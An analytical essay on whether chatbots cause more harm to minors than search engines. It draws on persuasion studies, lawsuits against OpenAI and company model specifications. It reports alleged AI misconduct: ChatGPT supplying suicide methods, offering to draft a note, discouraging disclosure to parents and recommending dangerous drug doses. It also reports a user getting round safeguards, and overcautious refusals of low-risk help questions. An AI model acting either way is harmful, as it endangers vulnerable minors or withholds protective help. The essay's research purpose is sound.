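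A proper comparison would be cheap and safe. Researchers could show children the same harmless paragraph, sometimes as a chatbot's reply and sometimes as a web page, and ask how much they believed it. They could also include a few errors to see whether children noticed them more often in one format.

Among adults, trust in AI makes persuasion somewhat easier. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy theories and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. But even people with low trust changed their belief by about 11 points more than a comparison group. So a teenager who says she doesn't trust chatbots could still find one convincing.

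Adults were also poor at noticing when a chatbot misled them. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people suspected it of making things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Children know less than adults, so they are unlikely to do better.

### From an opinion to an act

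A dangerous answer injures a minor only if the minor acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could change what people did as well as what they thought. They had chatbots urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, then offered them a real petition that required a name and email address to sign. In the first experiment, people who had talked about the cause were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

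Giving people a lot of information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act got more signatures, although the differences between strategies were fairly small. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions, so they may be a poor guide to what people will do.

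In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If dangerous acts follow the same pattern, the minors most at risk are those already inclined to act. A detailed plan and approval from a chatbot might be enough to get them to act, without any argument, and chatbots gave both in some of the persona tests.

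There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern extends to self-harm. Signing a petition is quick and easy, while fear and pain hold people back from injuring themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test higher-stakes behaviour, such as dieting. They also instructed their chatbots to push for the act, whereas companies train chatbots to discourage self-harm. The comparison group had a neutral conversation, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot gets more people to act than a well-written page would.

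Results from adults could understate or overstate how much conversation persuades minors. Teenagers tend to act more on impulse, and children may defer more to anything that sounds like an adult. But teenagers also often ignore advice, and a child chatting for fun may pay less attention than an adult paid to take part in a study.

How long the effect lasts matters more for some risks than for others. In the political experiments, a little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with expert humans, the chatbots' effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The same team, Hackenburg and colleagues, also had a chatbot and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The chatbot raised donations by 21p per person and the fundraisers by 7p, but neither had a detectable effect when people were given a new chance to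 donate about four and a half months later.

An eating disorder develops over months, so a single persuasive conversation whose effect fades would do limited damage unless the teenager kept coming back. But a stunt or an overdose takes only minutes, so a chatbot that briefly makes a teenager more willing to act could lead to harm even if the effect would have faded by the following week.

Even a small effect could matter, because a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of minors who act would increase harm by half, other things being equal. The persuasion experiments make an increase of that size plausible when a chatbot encourages a dangerous act, and a decrease equally plausible when it argues against the act.

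### Talking someone out of it

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for or against it. The chatbot could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory.

The harmful persuasion was easier to limit. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less able to promote the theories. A later correction could also undo the damage, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for it. A company that trains its chatbot to be accurate can therefore remove much of its power to mislead while leaving it able to correct false beliefs.

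The correction in *Just the Facts* was large enough to matter to individuals. In the second experiment, 23% of participants who had thought their conspiracy theory was probably true came to think it was probably false, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something unrelated. Facts might similarly correct a teenager's belief that a drug is harmless or that a crash diet has no lasting effects.

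The persuasion in these experiments came mostly from facts, and a chatbot has few facts to counter a girl's belief that "nobody would miss me", because it knows little about her family and friends. Appeals to feeling did little against conspiracy theories, but they might still comfort someone in despair. For the girl, it matters more whether the conversation leads to help from another person.

No published trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot makes teenagers more likely to seek help than a page with the same advice does. In the petition experiments, the people whom the chatbots moved to act were mostly already in favour. That offers some hope, because many teenagers in distress may be half-inclined to tell someone. A chatbot could help such a teenager decide whom to tell, when and in what words, whereas a crisis line at the top of a search page leaves her to work that out alone. But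 the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested hardly ever asked users why they had turned down help.

Support from a chatbot can also have some direct benefit. Bockting and colleagues cite the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, in which the chatbot had promising effects on symptoms. Clinicians checked all of its messages for safety, which no company does for the chatbots that teenagers use.

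## What can deaths and lawsuits show about cause?

The persuasion experiments mostly recruited adults and lasted minutes or weeks. Several American lawsuits concern young people who talked to ChatGPT for months and then died. The families have to show both that the chatbot gave bad answers and that it caused the death, so their cases address the question of added harm more directly than an audit does. However, most public information about the cases comes from the two sides' filings and statements.

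### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Tech Policy Press, the parents say in their complaint that he began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with difficult schoolwork and within months was confiding in it about his mental health.

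The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, including the one he used, and offered to help him write a suicide note. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* reports that they also allege it "wasn't just providing information" but was building a relationship with him and drawing him away from people who could have supported him.

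OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI also says he reported getting detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform and a website devoted to the subject.

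| | About availability | About the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The parents allege | ChatGPT gave him information about methods | It validated his suicidal thoughts, offered to help with a note and discouraged him from telling his parents |
| OpenAI answers | He had obtained detailed information elsewhere | It directed him to help more than 100 times, and he got round its safeguards |

His earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence about the risk he would have faced without the chatbot, which is *s* or *z* in the equation for added harm, so they belong in neither column.

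OpenAI says that he did find the information elsewhere, which is a stronger defence than the usual one that he could have found it online. If that is right, ChatGPT's factual answers may have added little to what he knew. But most of the parents' case is about the conversation, including the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and the availability of information on other websites doesn't answer that allegation. OpenAI also relies on the conversation in its defence when it cites the 100 referrals.

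According to Fortune (2025), the complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by him in the chat logs, 1,275 by ChatGPT, and 377 messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm content. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide crisis line also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 figure is compatible with OpenAI's 100 referrals. The flagged messages matter more because, if the count is right, the conversations went on even though OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the subject.

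The parents also blame OpenAI's rules for the model. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, they allege that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources, but also to assume the user's best intentions and not to ask what the user intended. If so, OpenAI discouraged the model from asking about intent, and the ability to ask is one of a chatbot's main advantages over a search engine.

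On the day the parents sued, OpenAI conceded that some of its safeguards might not work as well in longer conversations and said it was trying to fix this. The persona tests could not separate the effect of length from that of pressure, so OpenAI's statement is useful evidence, but it does not establish what happened in this case.

OpenAI also says that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored. The company offers this as evidence of other causes, but it could also strengthen the parents' case, because a boy who believed nobody else was listening might have given more weight to what the chatbot told him. The chat logs can show that he wrote this, but not whether people had in fact ignored him.

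The public has seen only parts of those logs. OpenAI said the complaint quoted them selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the company added that the family wanted to keep only some portions sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision about the rest (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)). With only the excerpts each side picked, it is hard to judge whether 100 referrals outweighed everything else in months of conversation.

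### How courts test cause

Courts usually start with the *but for* test, under which the jury considers whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. California uses a *substantial factor* test. Its standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as something a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The two tests usually lead to the same result, because in most cases conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

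Another source for the same facts doesn't settle either test. Under the but-for test, a jury must imagine events without the defendant's conduct, so the result depends heavily on which conduct it removes. A website with the same facts is strong evidence for OpenAI if the wrong was supplying them, but it matters much less if the wrong was telling a boy not to confide in his parents. Even if the wrong was only supplying facts, OpenAI would need to persuade the jury that the boy would have acted the same way on the website's version.

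When a family claims that a product's design was defective, the natural comparison is with a safer version of the same product. The Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when the subject turns to methods of suicide or self-harm. They could therefore win by showing that a more cautious ChatGPT would have saved their son, without showing that the existing version was more dangerous than a search engine.

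The substantial factor test can also help a family when the harm had two sufficient causes. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, which seems absurd, so courts hold that both did. A family might argue that a forum and a chatbot were like the two fires. The argument would work only if both had influenced the teenager, so a forum that he could have visited but never did would not count.

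A more common difficulty is that the evidence has to show that the family's account is more likely than not. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 minors would all have found the material by searching, and the chatbot raises the chance of harm from 1% to 1.5%, so fifteen come to harm instead of ten. If the chatbot prevented none of the original ten cases, it caused five of the fifteen, and the chance that it caused the harm to any one of these children is one in three. On those figures alone, all fifteen families would lose, including the five who were right that the chatbot caused the harm. If the chatbot raised the risk to 3%, thirty would come to harm and the chance would be two in three. All thirty families could then win, including ten whose child would have come to harm anyway.

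Courts have faced this problem in cases about toxic chemicals, and some have looked for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. No such estimate exists for chatbots, so the families depend on the details of each case, such as how soon the teenager acted after the chatbot's answer and whether they had been undecided beforehand. Chat logs can contain these details, which is one reason the sealed transcripts matter.

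Courts are also reluctant to blame a company for what someone else decides to do. Colin Doyle, a law professor at Loyola Law School, made this point about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after which victims' families sued OpenAI (LMU Newsroom). American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. OpenAI argues similarly in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, blaming their son's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT and other people's failure to respond to his distress. The 377 flagged messages would help the parents here, because it is harder for a company to call a danger unforeseeable if its own software had been detecting it.

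California lets jurors divide responsibility among several causes, so they could find OpenAI partly to blame and reduce the damages to match. OpenAI's filing leaves room for this result by arguing that the user's misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". Suicide usually has more than one cause, so a divided verdict would reflect it better than an all-or-nothing one. The coroner in the Molly Russell case reached a similar conclusion about online content.

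### An overdose and personal advice

Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, aged 19. He had started using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was between 16 and 18, for homework, computer problems and celebrity gossip. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation).

According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs and warned him of the risks. The parents allege that this changed in 2024 with GPT-4o, which helped him choose what to take next, suggested increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations, and offered to make playlists to suit his mood (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). They also allege that ChatGPT saved details of his drug use, used them to personalise its advice, and gave that advice in the authoritative language of a doctor (Insurance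 Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026)). They say it recommended a dangerous combination on the day he died.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. In the statements quoted in these reports, the company did not argue that he could have found the same advice elsewhere.

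That argument would be hard to make here, because his mother says some of the advice was false. If accurate warnings about the combination were easy to find, the parents could argue that a search might have saved him. But drug forums also contain bad advice, and he might have trusted a stranger's account of what had worked for them, so the comparison depends on what he would have read instead.

The months when ChatGPT refused his requests could provide some evidence about cause. If he took drugs during that time using information from other sites, that would support the view that refusals only send people elsewhere. If he took fewer risks until the model changed, that would strengthen the parents' case. But a before-and-after comparison of one person is weak evidence. He also grew older and went to college, and his drug use might have increased without ChatGPT.

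The alleged cause is also more specific than in the Raine case. A jury could ask whether he would have taken that combination on that day without the recommendation, and would not have to decide whether ChatGPT had shaped his state of mind over several months. The claim would look much weaker if the transcript shows that he took the combination before asking.

The parents cite a California law under which an AI company can't defend itself by saying that its chatbot acted autonomously. They still have to prove cause, and they acknowledge in their complaint that OpenAI is liable only if plaintiffs "prove they were harmed" by its product.

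### Ideas that a teenager didn't ask for

In October 2026 the father of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, sued OpenAI. The father's lawyers mention no request for dangerous information in their account. They allege that over about three months ChatGPT led the boy, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. They also say he had no history of mental health problems and the police found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations that brought the suit).

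The "already online" argument is a weak answer to these allegations. Gloomy philosophy is in every library, but the lawsuit alleges that a chatbot brought it up with a particular boy and kept returning to it. In terms of the equation, the allegation is that ChatGPT increased both *N*, the number of minors who come across the subject at all, and *c*.

If the boy had no history of suicidal thoughts, OpenAI could not use one of the defences it has used against the Raines. But this is hard to establish after a death, because teenagers often hide such thoughts. He might also have started the conversations because he was already unhappy, and only someone with the full logs could tell whether he or the chatbot first raised suicide.

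### The Florida State University suits

The suspect in the Florida State University shooting was an adult, but the lawsuits raise legal questions that would also matter if a minor had planned the attack. He has pleaded not guilty. The widow of one of the men who died sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued the company and more than a dozen of its affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

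The widow alleges in her suit that ChatGPT gave the suspect information that helped him plan. She also alleges, PBS reports, that OpenAI should have built the chatbot to alert someone when police might need to investigate. OpenAI has said publicly that the answers were available in public sources, but that addresses only the first allegation. To prove cause on the second, she would need to show that an alert would have reached the right people in time and that they would have stopped him.

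OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case. It argues that it could not have known what the suspect was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a judge accepts that it had no such duty, the case can end before anyone examines whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack. A dismissal on that ground would therefore not be evidence that ChatGPT was harmless.

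The two sides also disagree about free speech. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Does the law treat a chatbot like a website?

OpenAI argues that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars the Raines' claims. This American law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people rarely succeed in suing a search engine or a video site over what other people have posted.

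Section 230 does not clearly cover text that a chatbot generates. The law defines a provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. A stranger who posts a dangerous message on a forum is its provider, but no other person writes ChatGPT's messages, so OpenAI may be at least partly responsible for creating them. During oral argument at the Supreme Court in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text written by AI goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling.

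OpenAI could reply that a model recombines what other people wrote and responds to what the user typed. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from other people's pages, and a chatbot that quotes a web page and links to it does something similar. A judge might protect the link in a chatbot's answer but not the summary above it.

This defence would therefore tend to be strongest for an answer that closely repeats a public page, which is also where the "already online" argument is strongest. Both are weakest for new, personal material, such as a farewell letter to a named parent or a drug recommendation based on saved notes. The families also say their claims are about the design of a product, not about publishing, which is another way to avoid Section 230.

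Even if OpenAI is the author of the text, it could raise free speech as a separate defence, because authors have speech rights. In an earlier case against Character.AI, brought after a 14-year-old died, the judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and let most of the family's claims proceed (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). That was an early decision by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

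An older case shows why it is hard to establish liability for wrong advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a nature guide after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and it distinguished the guide from the charts that pilots use. It compared the charts to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one. A chatbot that explains in general terms how drugs interact resembles the book, but one that remembers what a user has taken and tells him what to take next seems closer to the compass.

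### One proceeding in California and nine state governments

California has coordinated many of the private lawsuits in a single San Francisco proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said that the court was about to assign a judge and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. They were still filing in October, and Tech Justice Law expected its latest suits, including the Habib case, to join the proceeding. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, such as Section 230 and how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but whether ChatGPT caused a particular death remains a separate question for each family.

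On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others, and that OpenAI made it agreeable to win users' trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and will keep adding to them. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards and parental controls.

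Florida sued OpenAI in June. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court, an early procedural win for OpenAI's opponents (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts are therefore set to consider similar claims separately, and they may disagree.

The main claim in the eight new suits is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). States that sue over misleading statements generally don't have to prove that the statements injured a particular person. A state could therefore win without showing that ChatGPT caused any death, or that it was worse than a search engine. It would also matter less whether the same information was online, because a parent who read that a chatbot was suitable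 for a 13-year-old was relying on the company's description of its own product.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one set of allegations filed eight times than to eight independent investigations, and the number of states involved doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

### What the cases leave out

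People bring lawsuits after something terrible has happened, and usually only if they find the conversations. Lawyers then choose the cases they think they can win. The resulting cases have the worst outcomes and the most troubling transcripts, so they can't show how often chatbots harm teenagers.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, talked to it about suicidal thoughts or plans in a typical week. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have received a bad answer shortly beforehand. A death that follows a conversation is therefore not enough to show that the conversation caused it.

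Deaths that a chatbot helped prevent never reach a court. As an invented example, suppose that 100 teenagers who discuss suicide with a chatbot in a given year would have died without it. If the chatbot prevents 30 of those deaths and causes 10 others, 80 teenagers die. If it prevents 10 and causes 30, 120 die. In either case, dozens of families could find distressing messages on their child's phone. Even if courts identified every death the chatbot caused, they would not learn how many it had prevented, so they could not tell whether it had done more harm than good.

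Some harm also never leads to a lawsuit. A teenager who develops an eating disorder or survives an overdose may never tell anyone about the chatbot, and a parent who can't unlock a phone will not know what was on it. The number of people harmed could therefore be higher or lower than the number of lawsuits.

Cases are better at showing how harm might happen. They can follow a real teenager from homework to a crisis over seven months, which an audit can't do, and a court can order a company to produce internal records that researchers would never see. If the full transcripts of Raine's conversations show what he asked for after each of the 100 referrals, they could reveal more about how a distressed teenager responds to being referred to a crisis line than any test with an invented user. But to learn whether his conversations were unusually dangerous, researchers would need to compare them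 with those of teenagers who wrote similar things and survived. OpenAI has such records, but a court has little reason to ask for them in a lawsuit over one boy's death.

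## Should a chatbot refuse a minor what a search engine would show?

A company has to decide in advance how its chatbot will treat every minor who asks a risky question. If a 15-year-old asks for an extreme diet, the chatbot can refuse, give general safety information such as what starvation does to a growing body, or write the diet and add warnings. It can also try to redirect her to a parent, a doctor or a crisis line volunteer.

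One reply can do several of these things. In CCDH's persona tests, ChatGPT often gave a warning, a crisis line and the full plan together. If it had left out only the plan, the girl would still have had the warning and the crisis line.

### The case for stricter rules than search

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot may have a girl's age, her weight and what she ate this week. If it can use those details to write her a diet, it can also use them to decide to decline. But SAFE-Teen found that chatbots often miss indirect signs of distress. A few fixed limits for all minors would protect teenagers whose distress the chatbot misses, but would frustrate some who are only curious.

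Unlike a search engine, a chatbot writes the answer it shows. That is a reason to hold the chatbot's company more responsible for the words, but it doesn't make them more dangerous. Refusal works best when a minor asks for new, personal writing, such as a farewell letter, which no website could supply, though another chatbot might.

A chatbot can leave out one dangerous detail and still discuss everything else, while a search engine can only show a page, push it down the list or hide it. The user therefore loses less when a chatbot withholds something. This supports strict limits on details, but it counts against refusing to discuss the subject at all.

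### What a refusal can cost

People who test AI models for harm to young users write in Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* that a flat, judgmental "no" can leave a teenager feeling shut down, while a supportive redirection can preserve trust. They base this on their experience rather than a trial. Van Meter and colleagues similarly thought chatbots' safeguards had become too restrictive for people in distress.

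A refusal can also withhold facts that protect people. A boy whose friend has taken too much of a drug at a party needs to know which symptoms mean he should call an ambulance. If the chatbot refuses because the question is about drugs, he is less safe than if he had used a search engine.

Talking to a chatbot may help too, although the evidence is thin. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The reviewers had serious concerns about bias in the survey, and Replika did badly in the tests by Liao and colleagues. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, one user wrote that an urge to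 self-harm had gone away after they talked to it. Ash had not given a crisis line in that conversation, so a test that checked only for a crisis line would have scored it as a failure.

The most common objection is that a refusal sends minors somewhere worse. Its force depends on how many of them keep looking. Let *r* be the share of refused minors who then find the material elsewhere, and *w* the chance of harm once they have found it. As before, *z* is the chance of harm for a minor who finds nothing, and *c* is the chance after the chatbot's answer. Refusing is safer than answering if:

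*r* × *w* + (1 − *r*) × *z* < *c*

The table uses the earlier invented figure of 0.1% for *z*. The assumed chance of harm is 1% after an ordinary search and 2% on a forum where strangers encourage self-harm.

| Chance of harm after the chatbot's answer | Refusing is safer if the share who then search is | Refusing is safer if the share who then go to the forum is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | below 44% | below 21% |
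| 1% | below 100% | below 47% |
| 1.5% | anything | below 74% |

The more careful the chatbot's answer would have been, the harder it is to justify a refusal. If the chatbot would have written a personal plan that is more dangerous than a search, refusing is better even when most teenagers then search. The table leaves out any benefit from the refusal itself. A refusal that persuades some teenagers to talk to an adult would reduce the risk further.

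### Where minors go next

Audits can't measure *r*, because the tester records the refusal and moves to the next question. Surveys have asked children where they would turn first, but not where they would turn after a chatbot refused. The available evidence is indirect and conflicting.

The research on painkiller packs suggests that some people stop at a small obstacle. But if OpenAI's account of the Raine case is true, at least one determined teenager used several sources. Most children say they would take a health question to a trusted adult first, so a refusal might send some of them to a parent. That is less likely for young people who have told only a chatbot about their troubles.

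Researchers could use a web-tracking panel like Iannelli and Ai's, with teenagers whose parents had consented, to measure how often a chatbot's refusal leads to a search, a forum, another chatbot or a crisis line. This wouldn't expose anyone to new material, but it would miss conversations with friends and parents, and teenagers who know they are being watched may behave differently.

### Thirty questions about suicide

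*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test of which questions about suicide chatbots answer directly. A team led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, wrote 30 questions covering statistics, methods and ways to get help. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated the risk that someone could use a direct answer to hurt themselves, and the researchers sorted the questions into five risk levels by average rating. They then sent each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each. Two researchers judged whether each of the 9,000 responses answered the question directly.

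McBain's team ran the test in October 2024 through cloud services rather than the consumer apps (404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*). Stamatis and colleagues later asked three newer OpenAI models the same questions. The table gives the share of responses that answered directly.

| Model | Very low risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
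| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56% | under 1% |

All three 2024 chatbots refused every question at the highest risk level, which asked for specific instructions. One level down, ChatGPT answered 78% of the time, slightly more often than it answered low-risk questions (73%). Elbarbary and colleagues report that, across the three chatbots, the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between the very-low-risk questions and those in the three middle levels. The chatbots apparently detected the most explicit requests but did not distinguish between lower levels of risk.

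Some of the high-risk questions were about how deadly different methods are. Public health researchers publish these figures, so a search engine could find them. The clinicians still rated the questions as high risk, perhaps because a direct answer picks out the most dangerous options. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

ChatGPT also tended not to answer some low-risk questions about getting help, including a request for online resources. It usually encouraged the user to talk to someone, but when it gave a hotline number, the number was out of date. On these questions, it was stricter than a search engine without protecting anyone.

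The 78% is based on only five questions, so a different judgment about one of them could move it by 20 percentage points. The researchers asked each question on its own and gave no age. They chose the clinicians for convenience, and another group might have sorted the questions differently.

In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025), McBain suggested that chatbots might answer minors' questions only up to the medium level and adults' up to the high level, and never answer those at the top. He wants professional bodies or legislators to endorse the limits, so that companies don't set them alone. The medium level includes a request for advice from someone with suicidal thoughts, so a stricter cut-off for minors would stop the chatbot from answering a teenager who asked for help.

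McBain also thinks a chatbot should judge a series of questions together. A question about statistics may be harmless alone but worrying after two questions about methods. A search engine has less reason to connect separate searches, while a chatbot already has the whole conversation. Judging the questions together would help with gradual requests, which a limit on single questions can miss.

These limits have been unstable in newer models. GPT-5 gave far fewer direct answers to high-risk questions than the 2024 model, but GPT-5.1 returned to the 2024 model's rate. One question accounted for nearly all of GPT-5.1's direct answers at the highest risk level. The three models answered low-risk questions about 90% of the time, so they had become less likely to refuse when refusing did no good.

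Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, but it also directly answered only 27% of the low-risk questions and 5% of the very-low-risk ones. Answering so rarely may suit a support service that prefers to ask how the user is feeling, but a pupil writing an essay on suicide prevention would learn little from Ash. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, so they had an interest in counting fewer direct answers as safer.

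Stamatis and colleagues also repeated CCDH's prompts. They judged 12% to 31% of GPT-5's responses harmful, depending on the subject, whereas CCDH had judged 53% of the GPT-5 responses it collected harmful. The tests may have used different settings, but the gap also suggests that the figure depends heavily on who decides what counts as harmful.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI accepts the "already online" argument only for text that a user pastes into the conversation. The model may translate or summarise such text, even if it would not have written it, because the user already has it and the added risk is minimal. But the model may not fill in missing details, or use a link or title from the user to fetch the material.

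For other requests, whether the information is freely available matters much less. If a user says they intend to do something illegal, OpenAI says the model should refuse, even if it would give the same information in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Its example is a school geometry question. In another example, a user describes a personal crisis and then asks where to buy an ordinary object. Any search engine would list shops, but OpenAI counts that answer as a violation and wants the model to respond to the possible danger instead.

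In conversations about mental health, OpenAI's instructions rule out a flat refusal as well as a full answer. The model should never change the subject or end the conversation, and saying that it isn't comfortable discussing suicide counts as a violation.

Under a rule in the same document, the model should never ask what a user intends to decide whether to help with a possibly illicit request. The Raines criticise a very similar rule in their lawsuit. The rule avoids interrogating people with innocent questions, and a user with bad intentions could lie anyway. But asking can reveal that a user is distressed, even if they don't answer with complete honesty.

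In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, and it updated them in August 2026. They put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. In higher-risk conversations, including those about dangerous activities, drugs and disordered eating, teenagers should get stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek support offline (OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025)). This approach is closer to what parents expect of a youth worker than of a search engine or a publisher.

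OpenAI still uses the comparison with search to argue for access. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers away from AI to keeping an earlier generation off search engines until they turned 18. Yet the article also promises stronger safeguards around risky viral challenges, which are already widespread. The two positions are compatible if teenagers should be able to use chatbots, but the chatbots should withhold some of what they could find on the web.

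Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), gives availability a more explicit place. It asks Claude to weigh several factors when a request could lead to harm, including how much its help adds beyond what is freely available, how severe the harm would be, whether there are signs of bad intent, and whether the answer would be general information or step-by-step instructions. Availability can therefore tip a decision towards answering, but it doesn't decide the matter alone.

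ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* describes an example from the constitution. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, Claude should assume good intentions and answer for the sake of safety, but it should be more hesitant if asked for instructions to make a dangerous gas. The two answers could contain many of the same public facts but serve different purposes. The same distinction would work for a teenager's questions about what a drug does to the body and how to take it.

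Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its Claude app, so it has less need for a separate teenage version. But some minors will use the app anyway, and others may reach Claude through other companies' products.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it. GPT-5.1, which readily answered high-risk questions, came out shortly after the October 2025 version of the spec.

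### Guessing who is a minor

Special rules for minors work only if the company knows which users are minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as the kinds of questions they ask, rather than verifying them (Ortutay, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, 2026). Users automatically get ChatGPT for Teens if they say they are under 18 or the system estimates that they are. When OpenAI began to introduce age prediction, it said it would apply the teenage rules if it was unsure of a user's age. Adults whom the system puts in ChatGPT for Teens by mistake can get out by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

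Getting the age right could matter a great deal. The chatbots in SAFE-Teen did much better when given instructions on how to respond to teenagers, and a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult would lose that protection. Estimating age from behaviour is probably harder to fool than asking for a date of birth, but a teenager who asks only one short question gives the system little evidence of their age.

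Many younger children use chatbots despite the age limits, and the system may also place them in a version designed for 13- to 17-year-olds. General safety information that suits a 16-year-old might frighten a nine-year-old or give them a new idea.

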